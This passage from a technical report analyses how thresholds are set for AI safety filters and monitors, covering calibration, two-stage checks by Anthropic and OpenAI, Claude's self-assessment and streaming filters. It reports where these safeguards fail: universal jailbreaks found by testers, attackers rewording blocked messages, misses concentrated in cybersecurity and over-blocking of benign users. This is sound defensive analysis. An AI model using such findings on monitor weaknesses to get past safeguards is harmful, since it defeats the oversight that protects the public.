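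Temperature scaling, a simple correction, removed most of the overconfidence and cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. It converts each score p to log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), and divides by a constant fitted for each model on labelled examples. The constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. Dividing by 9.0 turns a stated 99% into 62%.

Calibration lets whoever sets the threshold find the right one for a given filter, but it cannot make the filter better at telling harmful requests from benign ones, because the correction leaves the order of the scores unchanged. OLMo-2-7B had one of the lowest calibration errors in the test and still missed 54% of harmful items.

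#### Correcting for rare harm

Scores calibrated on a test set that is half harmful are far too high for real traffic, and Elkan gives a correction. On a balanced test, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only one in 10,000 real requests is harmful, the odds become 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%. A setter whose threshold is 0.02% should block that request, and one whose threshold is 0.20% should answer it.

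A threshold of 0.02% in live traffic corresponds to a score of 0.67 on the balanced scale. If harmful requests become twice as common, the corresponding score falls to 0.50, with F, H and the filter unchanged. The correction assumes that only the proportions of harmful and benign requests differ from the test, and that the requests of each kind look the same as they did there.

Nobody knows exactly what share of requests is harmful, and checking the probability that a request near the threshold is harmful takes a lot of work. If one in 5,000 of these requests is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 to find ten. This is another practical reason to prefer a cap on false positives, which whoever sets the threshold can check with a few thousand benign examples.

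#### Scores that ignore severity

Even a perfectly calibrated probability doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 4,000 items that human annotators, helped by a language model, sorted into five levels of severity. They set three policies, from strict to loose, for which content was allowed, and chose a new threshold for each filter under each policy. Even so, one filter, Qwen3Guard, had an F1 score on prompts that was 19.2% lower under the loose policy than under the strict one. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful items caught.

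Part of that drop comes from the test itself, because half the items count as harmful under the strict policy but only a quarter under the loose one. If a filter correctly classified 90% of harmful items and 90% of harmless items under both policies, its F1 would still fall from 0.90 to 0.82. The rest of the drop suggests that a filter trained on yes-or-no labels ranks requests by how likely they are to break one policy rather than by severity. Ding and colleagues trained their own filter to score severity from 0 to 100, with suggested thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 for the three policies. A provider that plans to change its policy often would do better to use severity scores than to move the threshold on a yes-or-no filter.

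### Why a threshold goes stale

A threshold suits one filter, one guarded model and one mix of traffic, and a change in any of them can make it wrong. For example, developers can use scores from OpenAI's moderation service to enforce their own policies. Because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service, it warns in its guide that policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time". A threshold of 0.8 set last year may produce different error rates today, even if the developer has changed nothing.

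Upgrading the guarded model changes the losses in the rule. A more capable model gives an attacker more help, which raises H, and it may cost more to run, which raises g. The upgrade affects a probe more directly, because the new model has different activations.

A change in traffic can greatly alter a filter's error rates. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds using short prompts, then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens. One probe missed 10% of short attacks and 88% of long ones. Another wrongly flagged 1.1% of ordinary short prompts and 82% of ordinary long ones. A separate threshold for long prompts might have recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the team mainly redesigned the probes. The design they selected missed 3% of long attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

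Smaller errors are common even without such an obvious change. Guan and colleagues set thresholds for four probes to give 1% false positives on a calibration set. On the test data, the probes' false positive rates were between 2.5% and 6.8%. With a target of 5%, the rates were between 10.4% and 19%. All four probes exceeded both targets, which suggests that the calibration data differed systematically from the test data. The two text classifiers in the study came closer, with 0.2% and 2.1% for the lower target and about 6% for the higher one.

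The problem remains even with statistical guarantees. The method in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) can guarantee a chosen false-alarm rate for text as a model writes it, but it requires calibration data from the same distribution as the live traffic.

Monitoring the firing rate is an easy way to notice that something has shifted, but it doesn't show what. A rise could come from a wave of attacks or from a new group of benign users whose work resembles an attack. To find out, the provider has to label a fresh sample of traffic from both sides of the threshold, because flagged requests alone would reveal the false positives but none of the misses.

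### A new threshold or a better classifier

A filter's ROC curve plots the share of harmful requests it catches against the share of benign requests it flags, at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold cannot lower both error rates at once, because it only moves the filter along this curve. A better classifier has a different curve, on which both rates can be lower.

In tests by Guan and colleagues, a stricter threshold raised the share of harmful responses that one probe caught from 89.6% to 98.6%, but it also raised the probe's false positive rate from 3.9% to 19%. In another comparison, a different probe and a text classifier each caught 92.8% of harmful responses, but the probe wrongly flagged 6.8% of safe responses and the classifier 0.2%. No threshold would have let the first probe match the text classifier, because even when it caught only 89.6% of harmful responses, it wrongly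 flagged 3.9% of safe ones.

A tester can check whether a classifier has improved by holding one error rate fixed and comparing the other. Cunningham and colleagues came close to this when they replaced separate input and output classifiers with a single one. They tuned both systems to the same refusal rate on WildChat and invited people to attack them. The attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries, and 2 in the newer one over 226,000. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four in the newer one, so chance could explain the difference. The two systems guarded different Claude models, although the team doubts this affected the comparison much.

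Using a larger classifier can also improve the tradeoff between the two kinds of error. Sharma and colleagues' 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from GPQA, a much harder science test. When the team tried larger classifiers and held resistance to attack constant, false positives on chemistry questions generally fell. The team concluded that the smaller classifiers lacked the knowledge to judge difficult chemistry. Loosening the threshold would also have reduced these false positives, but it would have let more attacks through.

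Provost and Fawcett show that the curves of two classifiers may cross, so the better classifier can depend on how tightly the setter caps false positives. Hu compared the general-purpose models by expected loss and found OLMo-2-7B the best choice when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But if 5% of content is harmful and the two errors are equally bad, OLMo's expected loss is 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for no filter. Hu used each model's default decisions, and a better threshold could change both the ranking of the models and whether a filter is better than none.

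Improving a classifier usually takes new training data and engineering work, and a larger one adds to the computing bill on every request. Moving the threshold costs almost nothing, and under a flat fee, lowering it saves computing. A provider that wants to catch more harm therefore has a financial reason to lower the threshold first and improve the classifier later. Until it does, the filter wrongly blocks benign users more often.

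## Setting the first stage of a two-stage check

A two-stage check avoids most of the cost of running a large classifier on every request. The first stage is a filter that uses little compute and scores all traffic, and the large classifier checks only the requests that the filter escalates. The second stage's threshold determines which of those requests the system blocks. The number of requests that get that far depends on the first stage's threshold, which therefore limits what the system can catch and largely determines the computing cost.

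### How the first threshold limits detection and sets the cost

The system blocks a harmful request only if the low-compute first filter escalates it and the high-compute second filter then flags it. If the first filter escalates 90% of harmful requests and the second catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%. Even if the second filter caught every harmful request it received, the system would catch only 90%.

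The two stages' false positive rates also multiply, which is the main attraction of the design. Anthropic points out that the first stage can wrongly flag many benign requests without frustrating users, because a flag leads only to another check. If the first stage escalates 5% of benign requests and the second blocks 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of benign requests.

The average computing cost of checking a request is

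cost = cheap check + escalation rate × costly check.

This sum replaces c in the break-even formula. When harm is rare, the escalation rate nearly equals the first stage's false-positive rate.

The figures in the table are invented. A service handles 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. The first check uses 0.1% as much compute as the main model's answer, and the second uses 20%. The second check catches 90% of the harmful requests that reach it.

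| Escalation rate | Cost of checking, as a share of the answer's cost | Harmful requests escalated | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 600 | 540 | 460 |
| 2% | 0.5% | 800 | 720 | 280 |
| 5% | 1.1% | 900 | 810 | 190 |
| 20% | 4.1% | 980 | 882 | 118 |
| 100%, with no cheap check | 20% | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |

Going from 2% to 5% adds 0.6 percentage points to the computing cost and catches 90 more harmful requests. Going from 5% to 20% adds 3 points and catches 72 more.

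The decision rule for blocking can be adapted to find where to stop. Let p be the probability that a request with a given first-stage score is harmful, and k the cost of the second check. Let d be the share of harmful requests that the second check catches, and w the share of benign ones that it wrongly blocks. F and H are still the setter's losses from a wrong block and from a harmful answer, and m is zero. Escalating the request avoids an expected loss of pdH and costs k + (1 − p)wF, so it is worthwhile when

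p > (k + wF) / (dH + wF).

Suppose k is 2 cents, d is 90%, w is 1%, F is $2 and H is $10,000. The setter should then escalate any request with more than about a 1 in 225,000 chance of being harmful. With the same losses, a single filter should block at 1 in 5,000, so the first stage should escalate requests that are up to 45 times less likely to be harmful. In the table, one in 18,750 of the requests added between 5% and 20% is harmful, which is enough to justify checking them. Only one in 400,000 of the remaining 80% of traffic is harmful, which is too few to justify the check.

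A setter who bears a tenth of the loss from wrong blocks and a hundredth of the harm would set the threshold at about 1 in 4,100. The escalation rate would then be 5%, and 190 harmful requests would be missed instead of 118. Computing makes up 91% of what this setter expects to lose by escalating a benign request. Users are unlikely to complain about too little escalation, because they experience fewer delays.

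The table assumes that the second filter does equally well at every escalation rate. In practice, the effect of screening requests with the first filter depends on whether the two filters make the same mistakes. If disguised requests fool both, most of the harmful requests that the first filter passes would have got past the second anyway, so screening lets few extra ones through. If the filters have different weaknesses, the first passes requests that the second would have caught.

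### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham and colleagues built two versions of a two-stage check for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the first, a small language model screened all traffic and escalated around 10% of it to the second-stage classifier. The small model used about a third as much compute as that classifier, so by the formula the check used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the second stage on everything. Screening accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share the team reports, so making the second stage more efficient would have saved little.

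In the final version, the team replaced the screening model with a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations as the main model generates text. The probe adds almost no computing, so the first term of the formula is close to zero. It escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the check used about 5.5% of the computing needed to run the second stage on everything. That is an eighth of what the first version used, which matches the eightfold reduction the team reports.

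The team also reports a 40-fold reduction in computing cost relative to the earlier single classifier, which ran on all traffic. Part of that reduction came from an updated classifier and improvements to the software that runs it, which together reduced the cost about threefold before the team added a first stage.

#### How the two scores combine

The second-stage classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that the team trained for this task. It reads the whole exchange, and the system combines its score with the probe's:

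final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are log-odds. If the probe puts the probability of harm at 90% and the classifier puts it at 10%, the combined probability is about 55%. If the classifier puts it at 1%, the combined probability is still 30%. The probe determines whether the classifier checks an exchange at all, and then contributes slightly more than half of the final score.

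The team tested such combinations on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information. The probe and the classifier together let fewer attacks succeed than either did alone. Their scores also agreed less than the scores of two language-model classifiers did, which suggests that each catches attacks the other misses. That helps when both score an exchange, but it makes the first threshold more important, because a harmful exchange that the probe scores below that threshold never reaches the classifier.

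On the stored data, a two-stage check with a probe outperformed the classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation, which corresponds to escalating about 1% of exchanges to the classifier. At the 5.5% escalation rate on live traffic, that fraction rises to about an eighteenth. A provider that planned from the stored data could therefore underestimate the computation its second stage needs by more than a factor of five.

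#### Refusals and red-teaming

The final system used less compute than its predecessors, but its refusal rate was 0.05%, higher than the 0.036% of the first two-stage version.

For the red-teaming, Anthropic gave outside testers eight questions about weapons and offered up to $35,000 for ways around the filter. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. It took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets all eight answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

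This is weak evidence of improvement. Testers had found five high-risk vulnerabilities in the first two-stage version over 569,000 queries. At that rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000, so finding one is little evidence of which version is stronger. The bounty programme can also miss weaknesses. It found no universal jailbreak for the first version, but experts working outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools. The results better support the more modest claim that Anthropic cut the computing cost eightfold without an obvious loss of protection.

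### OpenAI's reasoning monitor

OpenAI's second stage is a model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. In October 2025 the company released open-weight models of this kind, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as implementing an approach used in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. A developer gives the model a policy and some content, and it returns a classification with its reasoning. OpenAI can change what counts as a violation by rewriting the policy, without retraining the model. Whoever controls a system like this therefore manages both a numerical threshold for escalation and a text that defines what to block.

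OpenAI said that safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. If that total includes the reasoning itself, safety reasoning added about 19% to the computing used for everything else, compared with roughly 1% for Anthropic's probe-based system. But 16% is the top of a range, and OpenAI also uses Safety Reasoner to check images and video at several points during generation. The escalation rate is also unclear, because it depends on how much computing each check uses. Safety reasoning would add 19% by reading 19% of traffic if each check used as much computing as an answer, or 38% of traffic if each check used half as much.

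To limit this cost, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers that find content about sensitive subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only that content to the reasoner. In some cases it runs the reasoner asynchronously, so users don't have to wait for a verdict but OpenAI can still intervene later. The company often launches a model with stricter policies and more computing for safety reasoning, then adjusts the policies as it learns about the risks. If the share of computing spent on safety reasoning fell after a launch, an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI had made the first stage more efficient or had started sending fewer harmful requests to the reasoner.

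#### The checks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage check that scans conversations with all three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. The first stage is a topical classifier that looks for content related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The second is a reasoning monitor similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. It matches each response to a category in a detailed list of threats and blocks responses it rates as high-risk.

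Anthropic's probe scores how likely an exchange is to be harmful, whereas OpenAI's topical classifier only has to recognise a subject. That is probably easier, and a user who disguises their purpose may still reveal the topic. But if the classifier escalates much less traffic than there is on that topic, it will miss some of it. At a biology company, almost every request could go to the reasoner. OpenAI also runs more than one topical classifier on Sol and Terra, and escalates content if any of them flags it. This catches more harmful requests than any one classifier could, but also escalates more benign ones.

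For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added activation classifiers, which monitor the model's internal activations while it writes, as Anthropic's probe does. If the activations suggest that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the response, then either blocks the response or resumes it. Because a false alarm only delays the response, OpenAI can set the classifiers' threshold lower than it could if each alarm ended the response.

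#### Detection rates

The card gives the share of high-risk examples that the whole two-stage system detected.

| Subject | Prompt | Response | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

The system can detect only the examples its first stage escalates, so that stage must have escalated at least 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI might need a lower first threshold or a better reasoner, but the card does not break down the misses by stage, so it is unclear which.

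Checking both the prompt and the response helped much less for cybersecurity than for biology. Assuming the two figures for each subject cover the same conversations, independent errors would give combined rates of 98.7% for biology and 94.9% for cybersecurity. The actual cybersecurity rate is less than one percentage point above the rate for responses alone, so the two checks seem to miss mostly the same cybersecurity conversations.

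OpenAI deliberately made the test difficult by building it from borderline cases, past investigations and synthetic examples, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary traffic. The card also gives no false-positive rate with them, so readers cannot tell how many benign requests the system stops to achieve this detection. OpenAI does say that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, and that they can hinder benign users.

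A detection rate of 80.6% could be enough if an attacker needs many successful requests. OpenAI argues that serious cyberattacks take dozens to hundreds of turns, and that the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially if each turn needs its own jailbreak. If each request independently has a 19.4% chance of getting past the monitor, five in a row would get through about once in 3,600 tries. But with a universal jailbreak the attempts are no longer independent, because a method that works once is likely to keep working.

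The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. Some allowed AI agents to carry out long tasks. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks, but the institute expects that more testing would find similar ones. Unlike real attackers, its testers could read the monitor's reasoning and see the classifiers' labels in real time, so their results are not comparable with those of Anthropic's bounty programme. The results do show that OpenAI's argument about many turns is unreliable when attackers can reuse a method.

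### Delays and account-level checks

A second check that runs before the user sees the answer also makes the user wait. According to an OpenAI help page, users of Codex, its coding agent, see a notice during an additional check, and requests from developers' software may also take longer. The page doesn't give a typical duration. In the rule for escalation, the setter should add the value of this time to k. If a benign user would pay 5 cents to avoid the wait, k rises from 2 cents to 7 and the threshold more than doubles, to about 1 in 100,000. A provider that counts only its own computing cost would escalate more often than its users would want.

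Additional checks may also run for a time on every request an account sends to Sol or Terra, whatever its content, if OpenAI's systems have recently marked many of the account's requests as potentially risky. Activity in Codex can affect the same user's requests in ChatGPT. The checks end when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria, and new risky activity can extend them.

The escalation rate for such an account is 100%, so even requests that don't look suspicious get the additional check. This makes sense if repeated flags are good evidence about the user, because every request from that account is then more likely to be harmful. But a security researcher's legitimate work can also trigger repeated flags, and then even a request to draft an email may take longer.

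Account-level checks can also use a lot of compute. If 1% of accounts were under these checks and sent five times as many requests as other accounts on average, they would produce about 4.8% of all traffic, nearly as much as Anthropic's probe escalates in total.

#### The offer of a faster model

While the user waits, OpenAI may offer to retry the request with Luna, a faster, less capable model that does not use this additional check. The topical classifier and the reasoning monitor still cover Luna, but it has no activation classifiers. Through this control, Codex switches to Luna only if the user chooses it.

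This offer can make escalation lower the provider's bill instead of raising it. Suppose an additional check costs 20% as much as an answer from Sol, and Luna's answer also costs 20%. Each user who switches saves the provider up to 80% of the cost of a Sol answer. The savings would cover the additional checks if at least a quarter of the users who face one switch to Luna. In practice the share would have to be higher, because Sol has usually done some of the work before the pause.

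A slow second check would encourage more users to switch models, so a provider could save money by giving that check too little computing power. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests it does this. An auditor could look for this by comparing the length of the delay with the share of users who switch.

OpenAI expected such interruptions to continue with Astra. Before the release, it warned that extra safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work not directly related to cybersecurity.

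### Finding what the first stage missed

A two-stage check runs its second stage only on requests that the first stage escalates. A provider that reviews only those requests can measure how well the second stage works but not how much harm the first stage misses.

Running the costly check on a random sample of passed traffic would help, but very little of that traffic is harmful. In the invented example with a 5% escalation rate, 9.5 million requests pass the first stage, and 100 of them are harmful. A sample would need about 950,000 requests to include ten harmful ones, and checking them all would cost $19,000 in computing. If the costly check wrongly flags 1% of benign requests, someone would also have to sort through about 9,500 false alarms.

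Anthropic has a cheaper way to check all traffic again. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

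On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't measure how many harmful conversations both missed. At the harm rate in the table, a 1% false-positive rate would also mean that fewer than 1% of flagged conversations are harmful.

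The method takes little extra computing because the conversation is still in Claude's cache and Claude has to read only the short new instruction. A separate classifier has to read the whole conversation. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, says the assessment takes about ten output tokens and adds less than 2% to inference computing. The average answer in Sharma and colleagues' Claude.ai sample had 607 tokens, so ten more would add 1.6% to the output.

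Reusing the cache also means the first stage no longer has to be a small model, as it usually does. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic tested self-assessment on models of four sizes at a 1% false-positive rate. The smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. To get that kind of judgement from an ordinary two-stage check, a provider would have to pay to run a second large model on all traffic, whereas self-assessment uses the model that has already processed it.

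However, it works poorly for blocking messages in real time. In the tests that 凤凰网 describes, blocking messages based on the assessment only reduced attackers' success rate from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see which messages were blocked and reword them. Anthropic therefore uses it to monitor messages afterwards. Each night, its systems group the flags by organisation and refer accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team.

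Grouping conversations by account makes a 1% false-positive rate much easier to tolerate. If an innocent account has 20 conversations in a day and the errors are independent, it has an 18% chance of at least one flag but only a 0.1% chance of three or more. With a 78% detection rate, an account with ten harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three flags. The independence assumption is optimistic, since a virologist's conversations may all look suspicious for the same reason.

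Zhang and colleagues report that, since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. 凤凰网 gives the example of one API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Because self-assessment runs only after Claude has answered, a lower threshold saves no computing on that answer and gives Anthropic more flags to investigate. That extra work is a reason to set the threshold higher.

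## Setting the point at which a response is stopped midway

A streaming filter, which checks a response while the model is still writing it, can save tokens and limit how much harmful text reaches the user. However, it bases its decision on less text than a filter that waits for the complete response, and each extra check is another chance to stop a harmless response.

### How often to check

Some filters check every token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, an open-weight safety classifier, receives the user's prompt at the same time as the model it guards. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it then labels each token that model generates as safe, unsafe or controversial.

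*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the response at the end of each sentence. A buffer holds back each sentence until the filter has checked it, while the model writes the next one. The user therefore sees only text that has passed the filter, and stopping a response wastes only the computing used for about one sentence.

In one simulation, an average response had 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and each check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the model for every check added 576 milliseconds to a response. Checking in parallel added only 36 milliseconds, as long as the model wrote no faster than 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote chunks faster than the filter could check them, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this limit as a ratio, the filter's time per decision divided by the model's time per token. If the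 ratio is below one, the decision arrives before the next token reaches the user.

### Less text and more chances to be wrong

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how well classifiers trained on complete responses judge unfinished ones. The largest, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign responses when it read them whole and 36.8% when it read the same responses as they grew. It had not been trained on unfinished text, and it now had many chances to flag each response.

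Most of that increase was avoidable. The team trained a streaming monitor of the same size on labels for individual tokens as well as whole responses, and it wrongly flagged only 2.3%.

Even a well-trained streaming filter can't check text the model has not yet written. *FreoStream* (2026) says this is why such filters stop sensitive but benign responses and miss some jailbreaks. A response that opens with how a poison works, for instance, may go on to explain first aid. In an example from Li and colleagues, a response condemns poaching and then gives instructions for it.

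*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares where filters stop a response with where the harm begins. Human annotators marked the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. Both Qwen3Guard's streaming version and Li and colleagues' monitor tended to stop before the first marked token. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the filters' tendency to react to keywords.

A very early average stopping point does not by itself show that a filter is good. All 300 responses turned out to be harmful, so stopping them was correct, and a filter that has read the prompt may have good reason to expect harm. But a filter that reacts to an opening or a keyword will also stop benign responses that share it.

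### Calibrating one threshold for the whole response

Someone who sets the threshold by controlling the error rate of each check still doesn't know how many responses the filter will wrongly stop. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this problem by defining false positives and false negatives over the whole response.

Their monitor uses a signal from a second model, which estimates after each step how likely the output is to be safe, given everything written so far. A step can be a token, a line of reasoning or a turn in a conversation. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate, s, falls below a threshold, λ, which is the same at every step. Because the score measures safety rather than harm, raising λ makes the monitor stricter. The two risks are:

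false-alarm risk = probability that s < λ at some step, if the response is safe

missed-detection risk = probability that s ≥ λ at every step, if the response is unsafe

A safe response causes a false alarm only if its lowest score is below λ. The setter can therefore calibrate the threshold using only the lowest score from each safe response in a labelled sample.

The setter then chooses a tolerable false-alarm rate, ε. The first of two calibration methods, conformal risk control, takes the largest λ for which

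(false alarms in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where n is the number of safe responses in the sample. With 999 safe responses and a limit of 5%, λ can be high enough to cause 49 false alarms in the sample. The method needs at least 19 safe responses for a limit of 5% and 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

This keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit on average, but an unlucky sample can still produce a threshold whose false-alarm rate exceeds it. Like Tong and colleagues' method, the second method guards against this by using an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate. At 95% confidence, it allows only about 35 false alarms among the same 999 responses, so the monitor has to be more lenient and will miss more harm.

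The setter can instead limit missed detections by choosing the smallest λ that keeps them within the limit on a set of unsafe responses, but this does not cap false alarms.

#### Results on mathematics and harmful text

Schirmer and colleagues first tested the monitor on mathematics, where an unsafe output is a wrong solution. Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Mistral model wrote step-by-step answers, and a model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step. Claude solved 90% of the problems and the Mistral model solved 26%. Both calibration methods met their guarantees and, on average, raised the alarm about halfway through a wrong solution.

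The team compared the single threshold with e-valuator, a more complex monitor that trains a separate estimator for every step and uses the whole history of scores. One of its two versions caught the most wrong solutions at strict limits, but on the Mistral model it exceeded the false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%. Both versions raised their alarms much later than the single threshold did, so they would save fewer tokens.

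For harmful text, the results depended mainly on the signal. When a monitor trained on Li and colleagues' dataset scored individual responses from that dataset, the single threshold caught nearly all the harmful ones. When the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard scored conversations in which people tried to draw harmful answers from a model, the single threshold caught less than 80%. False alarms stayed within the limit in both cases, so a guarantee on false alarms can hold even when the monitor misses a lot of harm.

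The monitor caught fewer wrong solutions when it used the writing model's own confidence in each token, which requires no extra computing, instead of the mathematics checker. At a false-alarm limit of 30%, it caught about half of them, compared with over 90% using the checker.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee holds only if the labelled calibration data match live traffic. A guarantee on false alarms requires only the safe responses to match, so attackers can't easily invalidate it, although new customers or a new version of the guarded model can. A guarantee on missed detections is less reliable, because attackers can change their prompts.

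The guarantee also limits the false-alarm rate only on average across safe responses, not for each kind of user. A 5% rate overall could mean 1% for most people and 40% for microbiologists. Long responses are also likely to trigger more false alarms, because the monitor checks them more often against the same threshold. Schirmer and colleagues suggest separate thresholds for different steps as future work.

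### Requiring more than one alarm

A streaming filter can also require several alarms before it stops a response. The required number acts as a second threshold, because raising it reduces false positives and increases misses even if the score threshold stays the same.

Li and colleagues' version of the filter stops a response once it has flagged k tokens, adjacent or not. Raising k increased precision from about 84% to 98% and reduced the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. About 44% of the responses in their dataset are harmful, so these figures imply that false positives fell from roughly 15% of benign responses to 1.5%. The team argues that service providers should choose k to suit the use, with a low k for children's content and a higher one for customer service.

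Qwen3Guard's official setting requires two consecutive alarms. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, tested this rule on 2,935 truncated passages of model reasoning, using GPT-4o to judge which were unsafe. They counted both "unsafe" and "controversial" labels from Qwen3Guard as alarms.

| Consecutive alarms required | Precision | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.2% | 104 | 904 |
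| 3 | 94.8% | 92 | 942 |
| 4 | 95.0% | 88 | 949 |
| 5 | 95.2% | 81 | 990 |

Requiring five alarms instead of two removed 23 false alarms but added 86 misses, so the team kept the official setting of two. That was reasonable for collecting unsafe passages to train a model, but two may not be the right number for a filter on live traffic.

About 88% of the passages were unsafe, so even a filter that flagged everything would have had a precision of 88%. The figures imply that when two alarms were required to stop a response, Qwen3Guard caught about 65% of the unsafe passages and wrongly flagged about 30% of the safe ones. When five were required, it caught about 62% and wrongly flagged 24%. At these rates, if only one response in 10,000 were harmful, requiring five alarms would prevent about 20,000 wrong stops for each additional harmful response it missed. The safe passages came from a collection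 of jailbreak prompts, so ordinary traffic would produce far fewer false alarms under either rule, but the best number of alarms would still depend heavily on how rare harm is.

Anyone who publishes or audits a score threshold therefore also needs to give k, the number of alarms required to stop a response. A provider could double the number of wrong stops by changing k while truthfully reporting that the threshold had not changed. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to escalation. It counts borderline scores in models that write by repeatedly refining a whole text, and sends a case to a stronger probe when the count is high enough.

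### Rolling probes

A filter can also average neighbouring scores, as Cunningham and colleagues' classifier does. The rolling probe that Guan and colleagues tested averages its token scores over every run of 16 tokens and takes the highest average so far.

The team compared it with other probes and with two text classifiers on responses from a 32-billion-parameter model. They checked each response every 32 characters and calibrated each threshold on the highest score each safe response reached, much as Schirmer and colleagues do.

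| Filter | Harmful responses caught | Median point of first alarm | Safe responses wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling probe | 91.3% | 14.3% of the response | 1.7% |
| Probe averaging all tokens | 90.8% | 29.1% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, streaming version | 94.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% |
| Text classifier trained by the team | 57.5% | 15.8% | 16.3% |

The team's own text classifier performed almost as well as Qwen3Guard on complete responses, so a filter's results on complete responses are little help in predicting how well it will work partway through one.

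The rolling probe and Qwen3Guard are harder to rank. Their thresholds were set for the same false-positive rate, but the actual rates differed. Qwen3Guard might lose its lead in detection if a stricter threshold lowered its false-positive rate to the rolling probe's 1.7%. The test set also had only 172 safe responses, so the difference is between about 3 false alarms and about 10. The calibration set had only 28 safe responses. By Schirmer and colleagues' first method, a sample that small supports a 5% limit only if the threshold causes no false alarms in it.

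The difference in computation is much clearer. The text classifier Qwen3Guard needed 3.4 trillion extra arithmetic operations per interaction, about 760,000 times as many as a probe. By the same method of counting, the 32-billion-parameter model itself needs about 28 trillion, so Qwen3Guard adds about 12% to the model's computation.

Neither threshold transferred well to other models. With the target again set at 5%, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 17.6% of safe responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the rolling probe wrongly flagged 8.3%. The probe read these responses through the original 32-billion-parameter model and also caught fewer of the harmful ones, 76.9%.

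### What to do after an alarm

Guan and colleagues also compared ways of handling the responses that the probe flags. They used a 14-billion-parameter model whose safety training had been weakened by further training on harmless data. Jailbreaks succeeded against it half the time. Replacing flagged responses with a refusal cut the success rate to 4.2%, and asking the model to rewrite them safely worked equally well. The refusal rate on benign requests rose from 10.8% to 12.4% with replacement and to 12.0% with rewriting. The attacks were fixed in advance, so these results don't show how well either method would work against an attacker who adapts to the filter.

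In both cases the system acted only after the model had finished the response, so it saved no tokens. Rewriting also uses extra tokens, because the model has to write a second answer. But it serves benign users better, since the model is instructed to keep the useful content of a harmless draft. It also reverses the provider's incentive, because a false alarm saves tokens when the response is simply stopped but adds nearly another answer's worth when it is rewritten.

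A provider could stop the response early and then ask the model for a safe version. If the first response were stopped 18% of the way through, the two attempts together would use about 1.2 times the output tokens of a single full answer, compared with twice as many if the system let the first response finish.

### Tokens saved against benign answers lost

Several studies measure how early a filter stops harmful responses. Li and colleagues' monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens. Yu and colleagues report the following results on five test sets.

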